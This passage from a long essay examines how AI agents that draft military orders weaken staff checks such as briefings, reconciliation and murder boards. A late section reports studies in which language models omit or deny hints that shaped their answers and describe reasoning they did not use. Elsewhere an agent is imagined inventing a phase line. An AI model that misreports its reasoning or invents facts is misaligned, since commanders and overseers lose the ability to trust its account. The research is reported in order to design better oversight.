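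How people use an AI tool seems to affect how well they understand the result. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, asked 54 students to build a small browser game. Some had an agent that edited the code directly, and the others had a chatbot that offered only generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The agent users produced better games but scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on questions about how their own code worked. The six agent users who accepted changes without review averaged 62 percent, and the seven who accepted them file by file averaged 78. These groups are tiny, and the file-by-file reviewers knew more to begin with, but even they scored below the chatbot users' average. Accepting changes without review resembles approving a machine's draft, while reviewing them file by file is closer to editing it.

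None of the participants in these experiments was drafting an order, and most were students working for an hour or so with older models than those available in late 2026. A better model might widen the gap, since a user with less to correct has less reason to study the draft. The experiments also provide little evidence about the write-up arrangement, in which an officer works out the plan before the tool writes anything. The plans officer at Fort Polk, for example, talked for 20 minutes before the tool began writing. Some research on writing suggests that this approach helps. *AnchoredAI* (2025) cites a study by Joshi and Vogel in which people who gave the AI longer prompts felt more invested in the result and reported thinking more deeply about it.

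### Feeling that one understands

A briefer may not know how little he understands. In 2002 the psychologists Rozenblit and Keil described an "illusion of explanatory depth," in which people feel sure they know how a zipper or a bicycle works until someone asks them to explain it in detail. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) cites this alongside a more recent experiment by Chromik and colleagues. People who had read an AI system's explanations of itself felt that they understood it, but they did badly at predicting its decisions in new cases.

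Clear explanations can make people overestimate how well they understand a subject, even when the explanations are correct. *Learning Science and the Illusion of Understanding* (2025) reviews evidence that accurate explainer videos can have this effect on learners. In an experiment reported in *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), people rated their understanding and trust higher when a language model added a written explanation to charts showing how an AI system had reached its decisions. These self-ratings don't show whether people understood more.

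An agent can produce this kind of explanation for its own draft, including a list of rejected options and the reason for rejecting each. An officer who reads the list aloud sounds like the captain who chose the crossing site. *A Tool-Invariant Framework for Teaching and Assessing Computational Methods* (2026) describes the same problem in its author's oral examinations. AI-written code comes with fluent comments, so students could seem to understand the code by reading the comments aloud. The author now removes the comments before the examination and asks students which decisions the AI made that they didn't.

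Asking the writer who contributed what to a draft is less reliable than it looks, because people lose track. *The AI Memory Gap* (2025) reports experiments in which people were worse at remembering whether an idea or a sentence was their own when AI had been involved, and worst when they had mixed their own work with the AI's. An officer who has spent an hour editing an agent's draft may honestly tell the commander that an assumption was his when the agent supplied it.

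These findings also give some reason to think questioning can work. The illusion of explanatory depth weakens when somebody asks for the mechanism, and Chromik's participants failed when they had to predict a new case. A commander who asks what happens to the crossing if the bridge takes twice as long to build is asking for both a mechanism and a prediction. The commander therefore has some control over the 80 percent in the illustration, because a fluent briefer does best when the questions are predictable.

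### "The machine said it was okay"

On July 18, 2025, officers on a course for theater army staffs at the US Army War College played a wargame set in the Pacific. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a team that had Donovan, Scale AI's system, which ran OpenAI's GPT-4o on a classified network. The organizers had discouraged the team from using it at the start because of lessons from earlier experiments. The players asked it for a plan as soon as the rules allowed.

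The plan looked valid but ignored limits on resources. The team realized this about thirty minutes into play, but one member still defended the plan, saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf write that the team nearly lost the game because it was slow to change course.

That answer was almost no evidence for the plan, because the player could have said the same of any plan the system produced, whether or not the resources existed. A planner who had worked out the plan by hand might also have refused to give it up, but a question about resources would have made him go back over his own reasoning, which contained the gap.

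Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal. It is one remark by one player, with no comparison team in their account, and GPT-4o is an old model by the standards of late 2026. The episode shows that an officer can defer to a machine after seeing its mistake, but not how often that happens.

Wilcox and Metcalf also describe an exercise on July 1, 2025, in which student strategists wrote policy options for responding to a Chinese cyberattack. Neither the students nor the AI mentioned Taiwan, and the lead facilitator, who had run the exercise before, noticed the omission. They conclude that generative AI can't reason about situations without precedent, but one exercise with one model is far too little evidence for that. The facilitator's part is more useful here, because he caught the omission from his own knowledge and could have done so whoever had written the options.

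### Briefing a colleague's draft

One objection is that officers have always briefed work they didn't write, so if the checks worked then, they should also work when an agent writes the draft. A division's operations officer, for example, may present an order with a dozen authors, and nobody expects him to have worked out the fuel tables.

The objection is a good one if the only concern is understanding. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) had 35 students, academics and professional developers each write one short program themselves and produce another with a language model. The researchers then planted errors in both programs and in a third that the participant had never seen. Participants found 88.5 percent of the errors in the code they had written, 80 percent in the code they had prompted for and 66.9 percent in the unfamiliar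 code. An officer who directed an agent closely may therefore know the result better than one who receives a colleague's annex an hour before the briefing. The comparison is loose, since these were short programs and some of the unfamiliar ones also came from a language model. Participants also differed in whether they noticed the loss, and 18 of the 33 who rated their understanding gave the same score to the code they had written and the code they had prompted for.

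The checks stayed informative because someone who had done the thinking was still available to answer questions. If the commander asked about the fuel tables, the operations officer could turn to the logistics officer in the second row. A sensible briefer had usually asked that officer his own hard questions beforehand, so the informative conversation took place in an office before the briefing.

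By the earlier numbers, if the briefer questions the drafter privately and brings forward only what the drafter defends well, 92 percent of what reaches the commander is sound. Even if the commander's own questions to a fluent briefer then add almost nothing, the final figure is about 93 percent, compared with 82 percent without the private conversation. An officer can ask an agent the same questions, but he would first need to know whether its answers are any better evidence than its draft.

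The briefer also knew which captain rounded her figures up and which one copied from the last exercise, and he checked their work accordingly. His colleagues risked losing his good opinion if their work was careless. An agent has no such stake, and a staff that changes models may have no useful record of the new one's work.

Commanders can allow for all this only if they know who drafted what. *AnchoredAI* describes earlier research in which people felt less ownership of a text the more of it an AI had written, but still named themselves as the author. They were also more willing to credit a human ghostwriter than an AI. A briefer who would readily credit the engineers with a paragraph may not think to mention an agent. The commander would then give a good defense its usual weight and believe that 8 percent of products defended that well are unsound, when the share in the illustrative figures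 is 18 percent.

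## Chief-of-staff review and the comparison of orders

Commanders question a drafter about only a few points. The staff checks the rest of an order on paper, mostly in the last hours before the commander signs. Section chiefs read their own annexes, other offices agree or object, planners check that the order is consistent with itself and with other headquarters' orders, and the chief of staff reviews the result. Most of this work compares one text with another, but who wrote the texts still matters, because the comparisons work best when different people wrote the annexes and the chief of staff relies on signs that distinguish careful work from careless work.

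### Section chiefs and concurrence

The section chief is often the only expert who reads an annex in full. At Fort Polk, section chiefs caught the errors in the machine's drafts. But some headquarters don't have an expert for every annex. In *Staff Processes in LSCO Part III*, a paper on division planning in large-scale combat, Harrell (2026) notes that the Army authorizes nine people for a division's planning cell. They include planners for maneuver, intelligence, fires and sustainment, but none for protection or for command and control. Harrell recommends bringing in people from the protection cell and the signal section. A planning cell without a protection planner has good reason to ask an agent to write the protection annex, but nobody in the cell would notice a mistake in it.

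Offices outside the section then review the work. The formal process, called concurrence, is used for staff studies and decision papers, in which an officer recommends a solution to a problem outside operational planning. The U.S. Army's 2014 manual, no longer in force, describes the process. The author sends the study to every office that its recommendations affect. Each office's representative marks it "concur", "nonconcur" or "concur with comment", and adds initials, name and telephone number. An office that objects gives its reasons in writing and, if possible, an alternative. The author must then change the study or explain in writing to the decisionmaker why the objection is wrong. The Army's 1997 manual, *Staff Organization and Operations*, also required the author to sign or initial this explanation.

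The Army has a looser equivalent for orders. If the staff can't agree on which course of action to recommend, the chief of staff decides, and the staff should tell the commander about any significant disagreement.

An agent can write a courteous, well-organized reply to an objection in seconds, whether or not the objection was right. The signature that the 1997 manual required is therefore more useful now, because it identifies an officer who claims to have weighed the objection.

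Agents also complicate revisions. Under the 2014 manual, an author who changes a study after circulating the final draft must recirculate it. A person who corrects one paragraph usually leaves the others alone, but an agent may regenerate the whole document and alter a figure that the logistics office has already initialed. An ordinary program can compare the two versions word by word and show every change, so the offices need to reread only the altered passages.

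### Reconciliation and the crosswalk

In reconciliation, the staff compares the parts of a single order with one another. According to the U.S. Army's 2020 guide, they check the commander's intent, the mission statement and the commander's critical information requirements (the facts the commander most needs to make decisions) against the concept of operations and the supporting plans, such as those for fires and sustainment.

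The guide offers two techniques. In the first, one leader (the operations officer, chief of staff, executive officer or lead planner) reads the whole order and tells the staff how to fix each discrepancy. This technique tests the document, and it works as well on an order drafted by an agent as on one drafted by a captain. Its main limit is reading time. At 200 words a minute, a 100-page order with 400 words a page takes 3 hours and 20 minutes to read. If a staff has 24 hours to plan, that is more than two-thirds of the time it has to produce the order.

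In the second technique, the sections meet and brief their parts aloud while the leader listens for inconsistencies. This relies on the drafters knowing things they left out of their annexes. When the fire support officer announces that the guns will shift at 0430, the engineer may know that her breach won't open until 0500, even if she didn't write down the time. If agents wrote the annexes and the officers are seeing them for the first time as they brief, the leader learns only what is in the order, and reading it would be faster. Officers who worked out the plan before a tool wrote it up can still contribute what they know.

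For the crosswalk with other headquarters' orders, the guide suggests that planners collect the neighbors' plans during planning. When two orders conflict, either headquarters may be the one to change its order.

The crosswalk is necessary because an order can be internally consistent and still put troops in danger. An order that omits a boundary, for example, may contain nothing that contradicts the omission. The U.S. Army's *FY 23 Mission Command Training in Large-Scale Combat Operation, Key Observations* (2024) describes an exercise in which missing division boundaries could have let two divisions converge from opposite directions.

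Agents should reduce the most familiar kind of inconsistency, in which sections work from different versions of the plan. The Center for Army Lessons Learned's *FY 24 Mission Command Training Program Key Observations* (2025) reports that staffs often concentrate on maneuver and fires and expect the sustainment and protection planners to adapt to the finished plan. The supporting plans then no longer match the main plan. An agent can redraft every annex each time the main plan changes.

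But a mismatch between two documents can also be a warning. Suppose the base order moves four battalions and the logistics officer has enough fuel trucks for three. If he writes his own annex, it disagrees with the base order, and reconciliation exposes the shortage. If an agent rewrites the annex to match, both documents show fuel for four battalions even though the brigade has trucks for only three.

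### An invented phase line

Suppose an agent drafts a brigade's entire order. The division has named its phase lines after trees, and the agent invents one that nobody drew, Phase Line Birch. In the base order, the lead battalion halts at Birch until a second battalion has passed through its position. In the fires annex, the artillery shifts its fire when the lead battalion reports reaching Birch. The engineer annex has a company clear the obstacles along Birch by 0400, and the sustainment annex opens a fuel point behind Birch.

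A leader who reads the whole order finds four passages that agree, and the agreement makes each one look more reliable. The line also passes reconciliation because the passages are consistent with each other.

The staff will probably miss the mistake in the crosswalk too. A brigade may add its own phase lines, so they don't expect to find Birch in the division's order. They will catch the mistake only if another headquarters' order shows a Phase Line Birch, for example because the neighboring brigade has already given that name to a line somewhere else.

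A reviewer working only from the documents has the best chance of catching Birch by checking the operation overlay, the map graphic that accompanies the order. The staff bases the overlay on the sketch of the commander's approved course of action, and Birch isn't on the sketch. But the overlay won't help if the agent generated it from its own text. A reviewer could settle the matter in a minute by asking the operations officer "Who drew Birch?", but would need a reason to ask.

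Agreement among annexes is good evidence that they are correct when different people wrote them, each working from a map. Suppose, for illustration, that two of an order's control measures are invented. If separate sections wrote the annexes, perhaps 10 percent of invented measures would appear in all of them, and reconciliation would miss an average of 0.2 per order, or one every five orders. If a single agent wrote everything from one draft, perhaps 95 percent would appear consistently, and reconciliation would miss an average of 1.9 per order. Human staffs had the same weakness whenever a section copied from the base order without looking at the map.

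Birch may also reach the battalions before anyone reconciles the order. After the commander approves a course of action, the staff sends out a warning order with the concept of operations and updated graphics. The guide tells staffs to send it quickly because "perfection is the enemy of good enough." If the warning order includes Birch, the battalions start to plan around a line that doesn't exist.

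### Completed staff work

The chief of staff decides whether a product is ready for the commander. A common standard for this is "completed staff work," which goes back to a memorandum that Colonel Archer Lerch drafted for the Army's Provost Marshal General. The Army and Navy Journal published it on January 29, 1942.

*The Doctrine of Completed Staff Work* (Lerch, 1942) defines completed staff work as studying a problem and presenting a solution in a form the chief need only approve or disapprove. The officer works out the details without consulting the chief, though he may consult other staff officers. He should "study, write, restudy and rewrite" until he has a single proposed action, the best of those he considered. The result is usually one document ready for signature, with no accompanying comment. As a final test, officers should ask whether, as chief, they would sign the paper and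 stake their professional reputation "on its being right." An officer who would not should take the paper back and rework it.

The memorandum soon reached the Allies. Smith (1943) issued it almost word for word, as *Completed Staff Work*, to the supply and transport staffs of First Canadian Army. One passage in the surviving text is garbled. Lerch had written that asking the chief what to do is easy and that answering looks easy for the chief. He then told officers to resist the impulse, and added that they would give in only if they did not know their job. The Canadian text omits the middle of this passage, so that asking "appears so easy if you do not know your job." The sentence is grammatical and nearly makes sense, so few readers would notice the omission without comparing it with the original. The error may be Smith's or a later transcriber's.

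An agent can produce the form Lerch wanted, a single recommendation ready for signature, in minutes and without the study he expected to come first. His final test still works if the chief of staff puts it to a person. An agent has no professional reputation to stake, so the officer who submits the product has to answer, and an honest officer who hasn't checked the fuel table will say no. Lerch's advice to leave out comments suits machine drafts less well, because the chief of staff needs a note on which passages an agent drafted and who verified them.

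### The faults reviewers look for

The U.S. Army has also given reviewers a checklist of common problems in staff studies. Its 1997 manual lists 15 questions, and its 2014 manual lists 17 because it splits two of the older ones. The table sorts all 17 by what is likely to happen to each problem when an AI agent writes the draft. The sorting is based on judgment, not measurement.

| Likely effect of an agent | Questions, shortened from the 2014 manual | Reason |
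|---|---|---|
| Removes most cases | Do facts appear for the first time in the discussion? Does the conclusion include discussion? Do new criteria appear in the analysis? Is the implementing directive missing? Must readers consult the enclosures? | These are faults of form, and an agent follows a format reliably |
| Makes them more common | Is the subject too broad? Is the discussion too long? Are there unnecessary facts or assumptions? | Extra text costs the drafter nothing |
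| Hides them | Is the problem badly defined? Are facts or assumptions invalid? Are there too few options? Are the criteria invalid or too restrictive? Is the discussion incomplete? Is the logic flawed? Does the conclusion fail to follow? Are resources or time too short? Does the recommendation fail to solve the problem? | Finding them takes knowledge of the situation, and the text reads well either way |

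An agent's draft can hide a failure to consider alternatives. A tired officer who has thought of only one solution may submit only that one, and the reviewer will see that the others are missing. An agent told to provide three options will provide three, but two of them may be included only to make the third look better. The reviewer has to ask whether anyone would seriously have chosen them.

A strong current model probably makes fewer logical errors than an officer who has been awake for 20 hours, so some of the hidden faults should also become rarer. The remaining ones are harder to find because the writing around them is as good as in the rest of the draft.

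### What reviewers infer from the look of a page

A chief of staff can't put 17 questions to every annex in four hours, so he uses each annex's appearance to decide where to read closely. A misspelled town or the name of a unit from the last exercise suggests haste or copying, while a table built for this operation or a note that a figure awaits confirmation suggests care. He also knows his officers, and he looks harder at work from a captain who tends to overestimate road speeds. These cues were never perfect, but an officer who wrote a bad sentence in haste often got a fuel figure wrong too.

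Smooth prose is weaker evidence of accuracy when an agent writes the draft, because the agent writes equally smoothly around a correct figure and an invented one. It also writes every section in the same style, so the chief of staff can no longer recognize the optimistic captain's work. Polish can even mislead him. If an officer writes his own annex at 0300, it may be the roughest part of the order, and a chief of staff who still trusts polish will spend his time on it and pass over the agent's pages.

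Suppose that two of ten annexes contain serious errors and the chief of staff has time to read four closely. If he can't tell from their appearance which annexes are bad, each bad one has a 40 percent chance of being among the four he reads, and there is a one in three chance that he will miss both.

The chief of staff would do better to choose what to check by how much harm an error could do, starting with boundaries, timings and the coordination of artillery fire, where a mistake can kill friendly troops. He could then pick a few numbers at random from the other annexes and have the responsible officers show him the source of each. Over several orders, these spot checks would also give the staff a record of how often its agent is wrong, and about what.

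Readers who had no part in the drafting can also help. Harrell reports that planning cells often hand a plan to the next cell by dropping files in a folder. He recommends a face-to-face briefing over a map, which he thinks takes 15 minutes. One reason is that the new team asks questions and sees needed changes that the planners miss after days on the same problem. When an agent wrote the plan, the planners may not have spent days on it, and the new team may be the first to ask questions about it.

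### What the commander signs

Unless they have delegated the authority, commanders approve an order before the staff distributes it, but they normally sign only the base order. Under the U.S. Army's 2020 guide, the base order contains the information everyone needs, and the annexes contain technical data and instructions for particular staff sections. Commanders can judge much of the base order from experience, but they can't judge a radio frequency or a bridge's load limit that way, and the unsigned annexes are full of such details.

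The U.S. Army's *Accelerating transformative technologies aids commanders’ readiness across the Pacific* quotes Brigadier General Shane Taylor, who heads the Army's command-and-control network programs. He expects AI to remain a decision aid, with commanders making "the final judgement calls." Commanders do make that call when they choose to attack in the north rather than the south, but nobody makes one about Phase Line Birch, because it is never presented to the commander as a choice.

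A signature on each annex would partly fill this gap if it covered specific checks. An engineer could sign that she had compared every bridge in her annex with the reconnaissance report. She is more likely to take that statement seriously than a general one that she has reviewed 20 pages, and an investigator could later check whether it was true.

### NATO headquarters

NATO staffs make similar comparisons across more headquarters. A higher headquarters approves the concept of operations before the full plan exists, so it can reject a weak idea before anyone writes annexes based on it, but it can't yet check the details the annexes will contain.

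The North Atlantic Council, NATO's highest body, represents all member governments and approves plans by consensus. NATO bodies often agree on a text by silence procedure, in which a draft circulates with a deadline and is approved unless someone objects in time. Silence is weaker evidence that an office read the draft than initials on a concurrence sheet, because an office that never opened it would also be silent. If agents make drafts longer, more offices will run out of time to read them.

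A multinational order, unlike a purely American one, must also be compared with national caveats, the restrictions governments place on what the troops they lend to NATO may do. An order can be internally consistent and still assign a contingent a task its government forbids. The staff will find the problem only by checking the list of caveats or asking that nation's representative, and an agent without the list has no way to avoid it.

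Many officers in these headquarters write English as a second language, so their reviewers already had reason not to judge a planner's thinking by the polish of the prose. Machine drafting may help a good planner with weak English submit a clear annex.

### Checking consistency by software

People are bad at comparing names and numbers across 100 pages at the end of a long night, but a program can do it in seconds. It would extract every unit, control measure, location and time from the order. It would then compare the units with Annex A, which lists the task organization, the control measures with the overlay, and the times with the execution matrix, the staff's table of which unit does what and when. An officer would look at anything without a match. If an officer drew the overlay from the approved sketch, this check would find Phase Line Birch immediately.

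A program can also redo the arithmetic. The U.S. Army's 2020 guide tabulates movement speeds and the time a column takes to pass a point. Suppose a column has to travel 48 kilometers at 24 kilometers an hour and takes 40 minutes to pass. The first vehicle arrives after two hours and the last after 2 hours and 40 minutes. An order that allows the column two hours is 40 minutes short, which is within the range of the timing errors at Fort Polk.

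The program needs a reference that the agent did not produce. If the agent drew the overlay from its own draft, Birch would pass the check again. Swapped phase lines are harder to catch because both names are on the overlay, so the program would have to work out from the map which line each unit reaches first. Much of an order is also ordinary prose, and an instruction to halt short of the wood east of the bridge does not appear in any table.

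A language model can check the prose for contradictions. It should preferably be a different model from the one that wrote the draft, because a second copy of that model may miss the first one's mistakes. An officer still has to review what it flags, and if most of the flags are false alarms, he will start dismissing them unread.

A program can find what is missing from an order by checking it against a list of required items. But an agent that drafts to the same list may fill every entry, even if it has to invent a boundary, and the program would accept the invented boundary when it would have flagged a missing one.

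Automating the crosswalk requires having the neighboring units' orders on the same network and in a comparable format. A brigade beside an allied unit may not have them, in which case a liaison officer has to compare the two plans on a map.

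## Murder boards and decision briefings

Software can check a fuel figure against a table, but it can't find out why a planner wants the brigade to go north. People usually ask that kind of question at the decision briefing, where the staff recommends a course of action and the commander chooses one. Many staffs prepare with a murder board, in which colleagues question the briefer as harshly as they can while he still has time to act on what they find.

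### Where the name comes from

The phrase "murder board" is American, and its origin is disputed. The language columnist William Safire found it in a 1916 Massachusetts newspaper headline about how the German police solved mysteries, where it was apparently a literal translation of *Mordkommission*, a homicide squad. *Up before the murder board* (2005), a post on the translator's blog Transblawg, quotes Safire and expresses doubt that the modern meaning grew out of the German one. Wiktionary's *murder board* traces the term to the US Navy, where sailors call petty officers "crows" after the bird on their insignia, and a group of crows is a murder. The entry cites no source, and the explanation may be a folk etymology. NASA credits the phrase to Hans Mark, who directed its Ames Research Center from 1969 to 1977.

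The term "murder board" also has more than one meaning. Transblawg quotes a dictionary that defines it as a rehearsal in which staff ask a public figure difficult questions before a press conference. Pentagon officials prepare for congressional testimony this way. Transblawg also quotes a Guardian article that describes the board as a group of experienced combat officers who vet important Pentagon missions and reject badly planned ones. A rehearsal panel may only make the briefer better at defending a bad plan.

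No US or NATO publication appears to define the murder board, which remains a custom. The U.S. Army's 2014 manual had a chapter on military briefings but no section on murder boards, and the 2020 guide has no such section either. Unless a headquarters writes the practice into its standing procedures, no rule sets who sits on the panel or whether the panel can stop a briefing.

### One murder board, step by step

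Practice varies, but a brigade staff that has to brief its commander at hour 20 might hold a board like this one an hour or two earlier:

1. The executive officer picks four or five people. They include a logistics officer, an intelligence officer, a planner who did not work on the recommended course of action, and someone who has briefed this commander often enough to imitate him.
2. The briefer gives the whole briefing as he would to the commander, and the panel interrupts whenever it likes.
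3. A recorder writes down every question that the briefer couldn't answer and every answer that a panel member disputed.
4. The executive officer goes through the list. He has mistakes on the slides corrected and assigns each missing fact to an officer who must find it before the briefing. If the plan itself has a fault, he decides whether the staff can fix it in time, should disclose it to the commander, or should ask for a delay.
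5. If there is time, the briefer presents the changed parts again.

In The Strategy Bridge's *Staff Tools and Their Discontents*, the Army staff officer Ray Kimball describes the failure that a murder board is meant to prevent. He gave a briefing at staff school without having thought about the questions his audience was likely to ask, and one of those questions derailed it. Afterward, an instructor asked him to name the exact point at which "the monkey climbed out of the back seat" and took over the car. Kimball thinks the worst briefers are those who refuse to yield when the facts are plainly against them. A murder board lets a briefer back down in front of colleagues, which is easier than doing so in front of a general.

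The murder board meets so late that the staff may be tempted to improve the briefer's answers instead of the plan. An agent makes late changes easier because it can redraft a course of action and its slides in minutes. But the briefer then has even less time to study the new version before presenting it.

Coaching can also make the commander's own questions less useful. In the earlier illustration, a briefer who barely knew the agent's text defended 8 of the 20 unsound products well, and a fluent one defended 16 well. A board that makes the briefer fluent without examining the product therefore doubles the number of unsound products that come through questioning well.

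### The decision briefing

The U.S. Army's 2020 guide gives a standard agenda for the decision briefing. The staff first updates the commander on the enemy, the terrain, and any facts and assumptions that have changed, and goes over the commander's requests for information. It then briefly reviews the approved problem and mission statements, the intent of the commander and of higher commanders, the enemy courses of action it used, and its method of analysis.

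For each friendly course of action, the staff presents the assumptions, the concept of operations, the results of the war game, any changes made in response, and the scores against the evaluation criteria. It then compares the courses of action and recommends one. The briefing ends with the commander's decision and guidance. In the example in the U.S. Marine Corps' *Military Briefing*, the staff offers three ways of accomplishing the same mission, and the commander may modify them or reject them all. Under the Army's process, if the commander rejects them all, the staff goes back to developing courses of action.

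The scores look more objective than they are. The Army's guide describes a simple technique in which the staff gives each course of action a number for each criterion, with 1 the best, and recommends the one with the lowest total. The guide warns that if the criteria are fuel used and casualties, the arithmetic could make one gallon of fuel equal to one casualty.

The weights given to the criteria can decide which option wins. Suppose a brigade can attack by a northern route that avoids a town or by a shorter southern route through it. The staff ranks the routes on each criterion and adds the ranks, and the lowest total wins. The northern route ranks first for casualties and second for fuel and time, for a total of 5. The southern route ranks second for casualties and first for fuel and time, for a total of 4, so it wins. If the staff counts casualties three times, the northern route wins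 with 7 against 8. An agent can produce either table instantly, and the commander needs to ask who chose the weights and why. The guide treats the table as a starting point for dialogue and advises the staff to remind the commander of the raw results and how the criteria were defined.

The guide strongly advises the staff to tell the commander about significant disagreement and discuss it with him, but does not make this an absolute rule. The advice helps only if somebody has a different view. A logistics officer who has made his own fuel estimate can object to the operations officer's plan. If an agent wrote both the plan and the estimate, perhaps nobody has a competing figure, and the briefer can honestly report no disagreement. The commander may then think that several officers examined the plan and agreed. To learn the officers' own views, the executive officer could have each section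 chief write down a preferred course of action, with a reason, before seeing the agent's comparison.

### Four kinds of question

The decision briefing depends on the drafter more than any other check does, because the most useful answers are often missing from the product. Good briefers leave things out deliberately. In *Get to the Decision*, Weko advises Army analysts who brief Pentagon executives to lead the listener from the problem to the decision without recounting how they worked through the data. They should generally leave out failed approaches unless someone specifically asked for one. If a 30-minute slot shrinks to 15, they should state the problem, go straight to the recommendation and invite questions.

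This advice assumes that the analyst knows far more than the slides show. Weko writes that an executive will never understand the material as deeply as the analyst does. If an agent did the analysis, the briefer may know little beyond the slides. Staff officers also write information papers, which are short summaries for senior leaders. Kimball says that cutting a subject down to its essentials for these papers often exposes hidden assumptions and missed questions. An officer who has an agent write the summary skips the work that would have exposed them.

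The questions a board or a commander asks differ in where their answers can be found.

| What the question is about | Example | Where the answer is | Can a well-read briefer of an agent's draft answer it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something in the text | When does the lead battalion cross the river? | The draft | Yes, as well as an author could |
| A rejected option | Why not hold one battalion back? | The memory or notes of whoever weighed the option | Only if somebody did weigh it and recorded the reason |
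| The evidence behind a figure | Where does 90,000 gallons a day come from? | The source document | Yes, if the draft cites the source and he has opened it |
| A changed condition | What if the division cuts our fuel by a quarter? | Often nowhere yet, so someone has to work it out | Partly, depending on his expertise and his grasp of the plan |

Answers to questions about rejected options depend most on what the drafter considered. An officer can trace a figure after the fact, and a competent logistician can work out how a fuel cut would affect a plan he first saw that morning. But if nobody considered holding a battalion back, the briefer has no earlier reasoning to report. A reason that an agent supplies when asked won't show that anyone weighed the option before making the recommendation.

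Questions about changed conditions are a good test of how well the staff prepared. The Army's guide suggests that, when developing, analyzing and rehearsing a course of action, staffs spend only a third of the available time on the base plan. The rest should go to branches, which are plans for events taking a different turn, and sequels, which are plans for what follows the current operation. An officer who took part in that work has already answered many such questions, but one who instead read an agent's list of branches knows only the branches on it.

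The guide recommends that the people who developed a course of action also help war-game it, but warns them not to defend it simply because it is theirs. A briefer presenting an agent's draft has less pride at stake and may concede a fault sooner, although the War College player who trusted the machine shows that this is not guaranteed.

### The plan that ran out of fuel

Suppose the brigade in the earlier example recommends the northern route. It would burn 90,000 gallons a day on that route, or 180,000 over the first 48 hours, while the southern route would need 140,000. On Monday morning the division expects to supply 200,000 gallons, so the plan describes the northern route as "supportable". At noon the division cuts the brigade's fuel to 150,000 gallons, and nobody updates the plan. The reduced supply would last 40 hours on the northern route, so the brigade would run out eight hours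 early.

The captain who worked out the plan faces the murder board that evening. A panel member asks what "supportable" means. She says she compared the requirement with the 200,000 gallons in the morning's estimate and hasn't checked that figure since. Even if nobody in the room knows about the cut, they know from her answer what to check, and someone calls the division.

When the new figure comes back, the captain has already considered one alternative, holding back one of the three battalions for the first day. That would save about 30,000 gallons, but she rejected it because the attack needed all three. It would also use exactly 150,000 gallons and leave no margin. She now recommends the southern route, which leaves 10,000 gallons to spare, and warns in the briefing that it will probably cause more casualties.

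Now suppose that an agent wrote the same plan and the briefer read it carefully an hour ago. When the panel asks about fuel, he correctly answers that the northern route needs 180,000 gallons and that the agent rated it supportable. The panel then asks what the agent compared that figure with, and he finds nothing in the text. If he guesses "the division's allocation," the answer sounds right and the panel may move on, and the commander would then approve a plan that strands the brigade.

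If the panel's logistics officer knows about the cut, the briefer can calculate the shortage as quickly as the captain could. But the briefer can't say whether 90,000 gallons a day is an average or a worst case, or whether anyone considered holding a battalion back, so the staff has to find out in the last hour before the briefing.

He could also say that he doesn't know what the plan compared. The panel would then call the division, as it did after the captain's answer, and find the error. The executive officer can make the panel more likely to find it by telling briefers beforehand that "I don't know" is an acceptable answer, and by always including someone on the panel who knows fuel.

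Authors can fail here too. The captain might have insisted that the division always sends more than it promises. But then the panel would have heard her actual reason for discounting the limit, and the logistics officer could have challenged it.

### Authors on video

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has begun to require something similar. Each paper submitted for its 2027 meeting must come with a video of an author explaining the work. The program committee writes in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that it requires the video because AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The conference still lets authors use AI, and reviewers may use it too.

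The rule makes a person show some understanding of the paper. But an author can rehearse a video and choose what to cover, and nobody can interrupt to ask about a skipped step. The video is therefore closer to a briefing at which the commander asks no questions than to a murder board. An author with a week to prepare could learn to explain an argument that he could not have found or repaired. This matters less in mathematics than in a headquarters, because reviewers can check a proof line by line whether or not its author understands it, while a commander can't check in advance whether an enemy will counterattack.

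### Could the agent face the board itself?

A staff could have the agent answer the panel's questions. It could draw on every annex, answer immediately and never tire, but its explanation of a choice may not describe what led to that choice.

Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested whether the reasoning that models write out before answering mentions what influenced the answer. They asked models the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to a particular answer. When the hint changed the answer, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning 25 percent of the time and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 39 percent. Longer reasoning was not a sign of candor, since the reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average.

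A commander can easily supply such a hint. If his planning guidance mentions that he likes the northern route, an agent may recommend that route because of the remark but cite the terrain as its reason. The Army's guide warns human staffs against letting "what the commander wants" influence a war game. Officers also hide this motive, sometimes from themselves, but colleagues who heard the remark may remember it.

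Asking a model directly how it reached an answer may not help. In *Reasoning Models Will Blatantly Lie About Their Reasoning*, Walden (2026) extended the hint experiments and found that models, even when asked about hints, denied relying on ones that the experiments showed they had used. Models can also misreport their reasoning on harmless subjects. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it had got 95, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the one.

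Other evidence is more encouraging. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, reported in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) that when a model needed several steps of reasoning to use a hint, its written reasoning nearly always showed this. A fuel calculation takes several steps, so the agent's written reasoning is probably a good guide to how it reached the number. It is a poorer guide to why the agent preferred one route, because a preference can affect the answer without any written steps. A staff that wants this evidence has to save the reasoning when the agent drafts, since an explanation written later for the board is new text.

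All these results come from models older than the best ones of late 2026, and from test questions rather than military plans. Rates also vary widely between models. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models to compare two things and then asked the reverse question separately. Sometimes a model gave the same answer to both questions, which can't be right, and justified each answer with a plausible argument. They found that this happened at a rate of 13 percent for GPT-4o mini and 0.04 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length first.

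A murder board can use the same trick by asking one session of the agent why the northern route is better and a fresh session why the southern route is better. If each session argues confidently for the route named in its question, the recommendation depends on the wording. If both prefer the north, their agreement is weaker evidence for it, because both sessions run on the same model.

Questions are even more useful when someone can check the answers without trusting the agent. The panel can ask which document and paragraph the 90,000 gallons came from, and an officer can look it up. The panel can also give the agent the new limit of 150,000 gallons, ask how long the fuel will last, and check the answer of 40 hours with a calculator. If the panel asks why the agent called the route supportable, the agent may reply with a plausible guess. The software's log of the files the agent opened would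 show whether it had opened the division's noon amendment.

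## Confirmation briefs and back briefs

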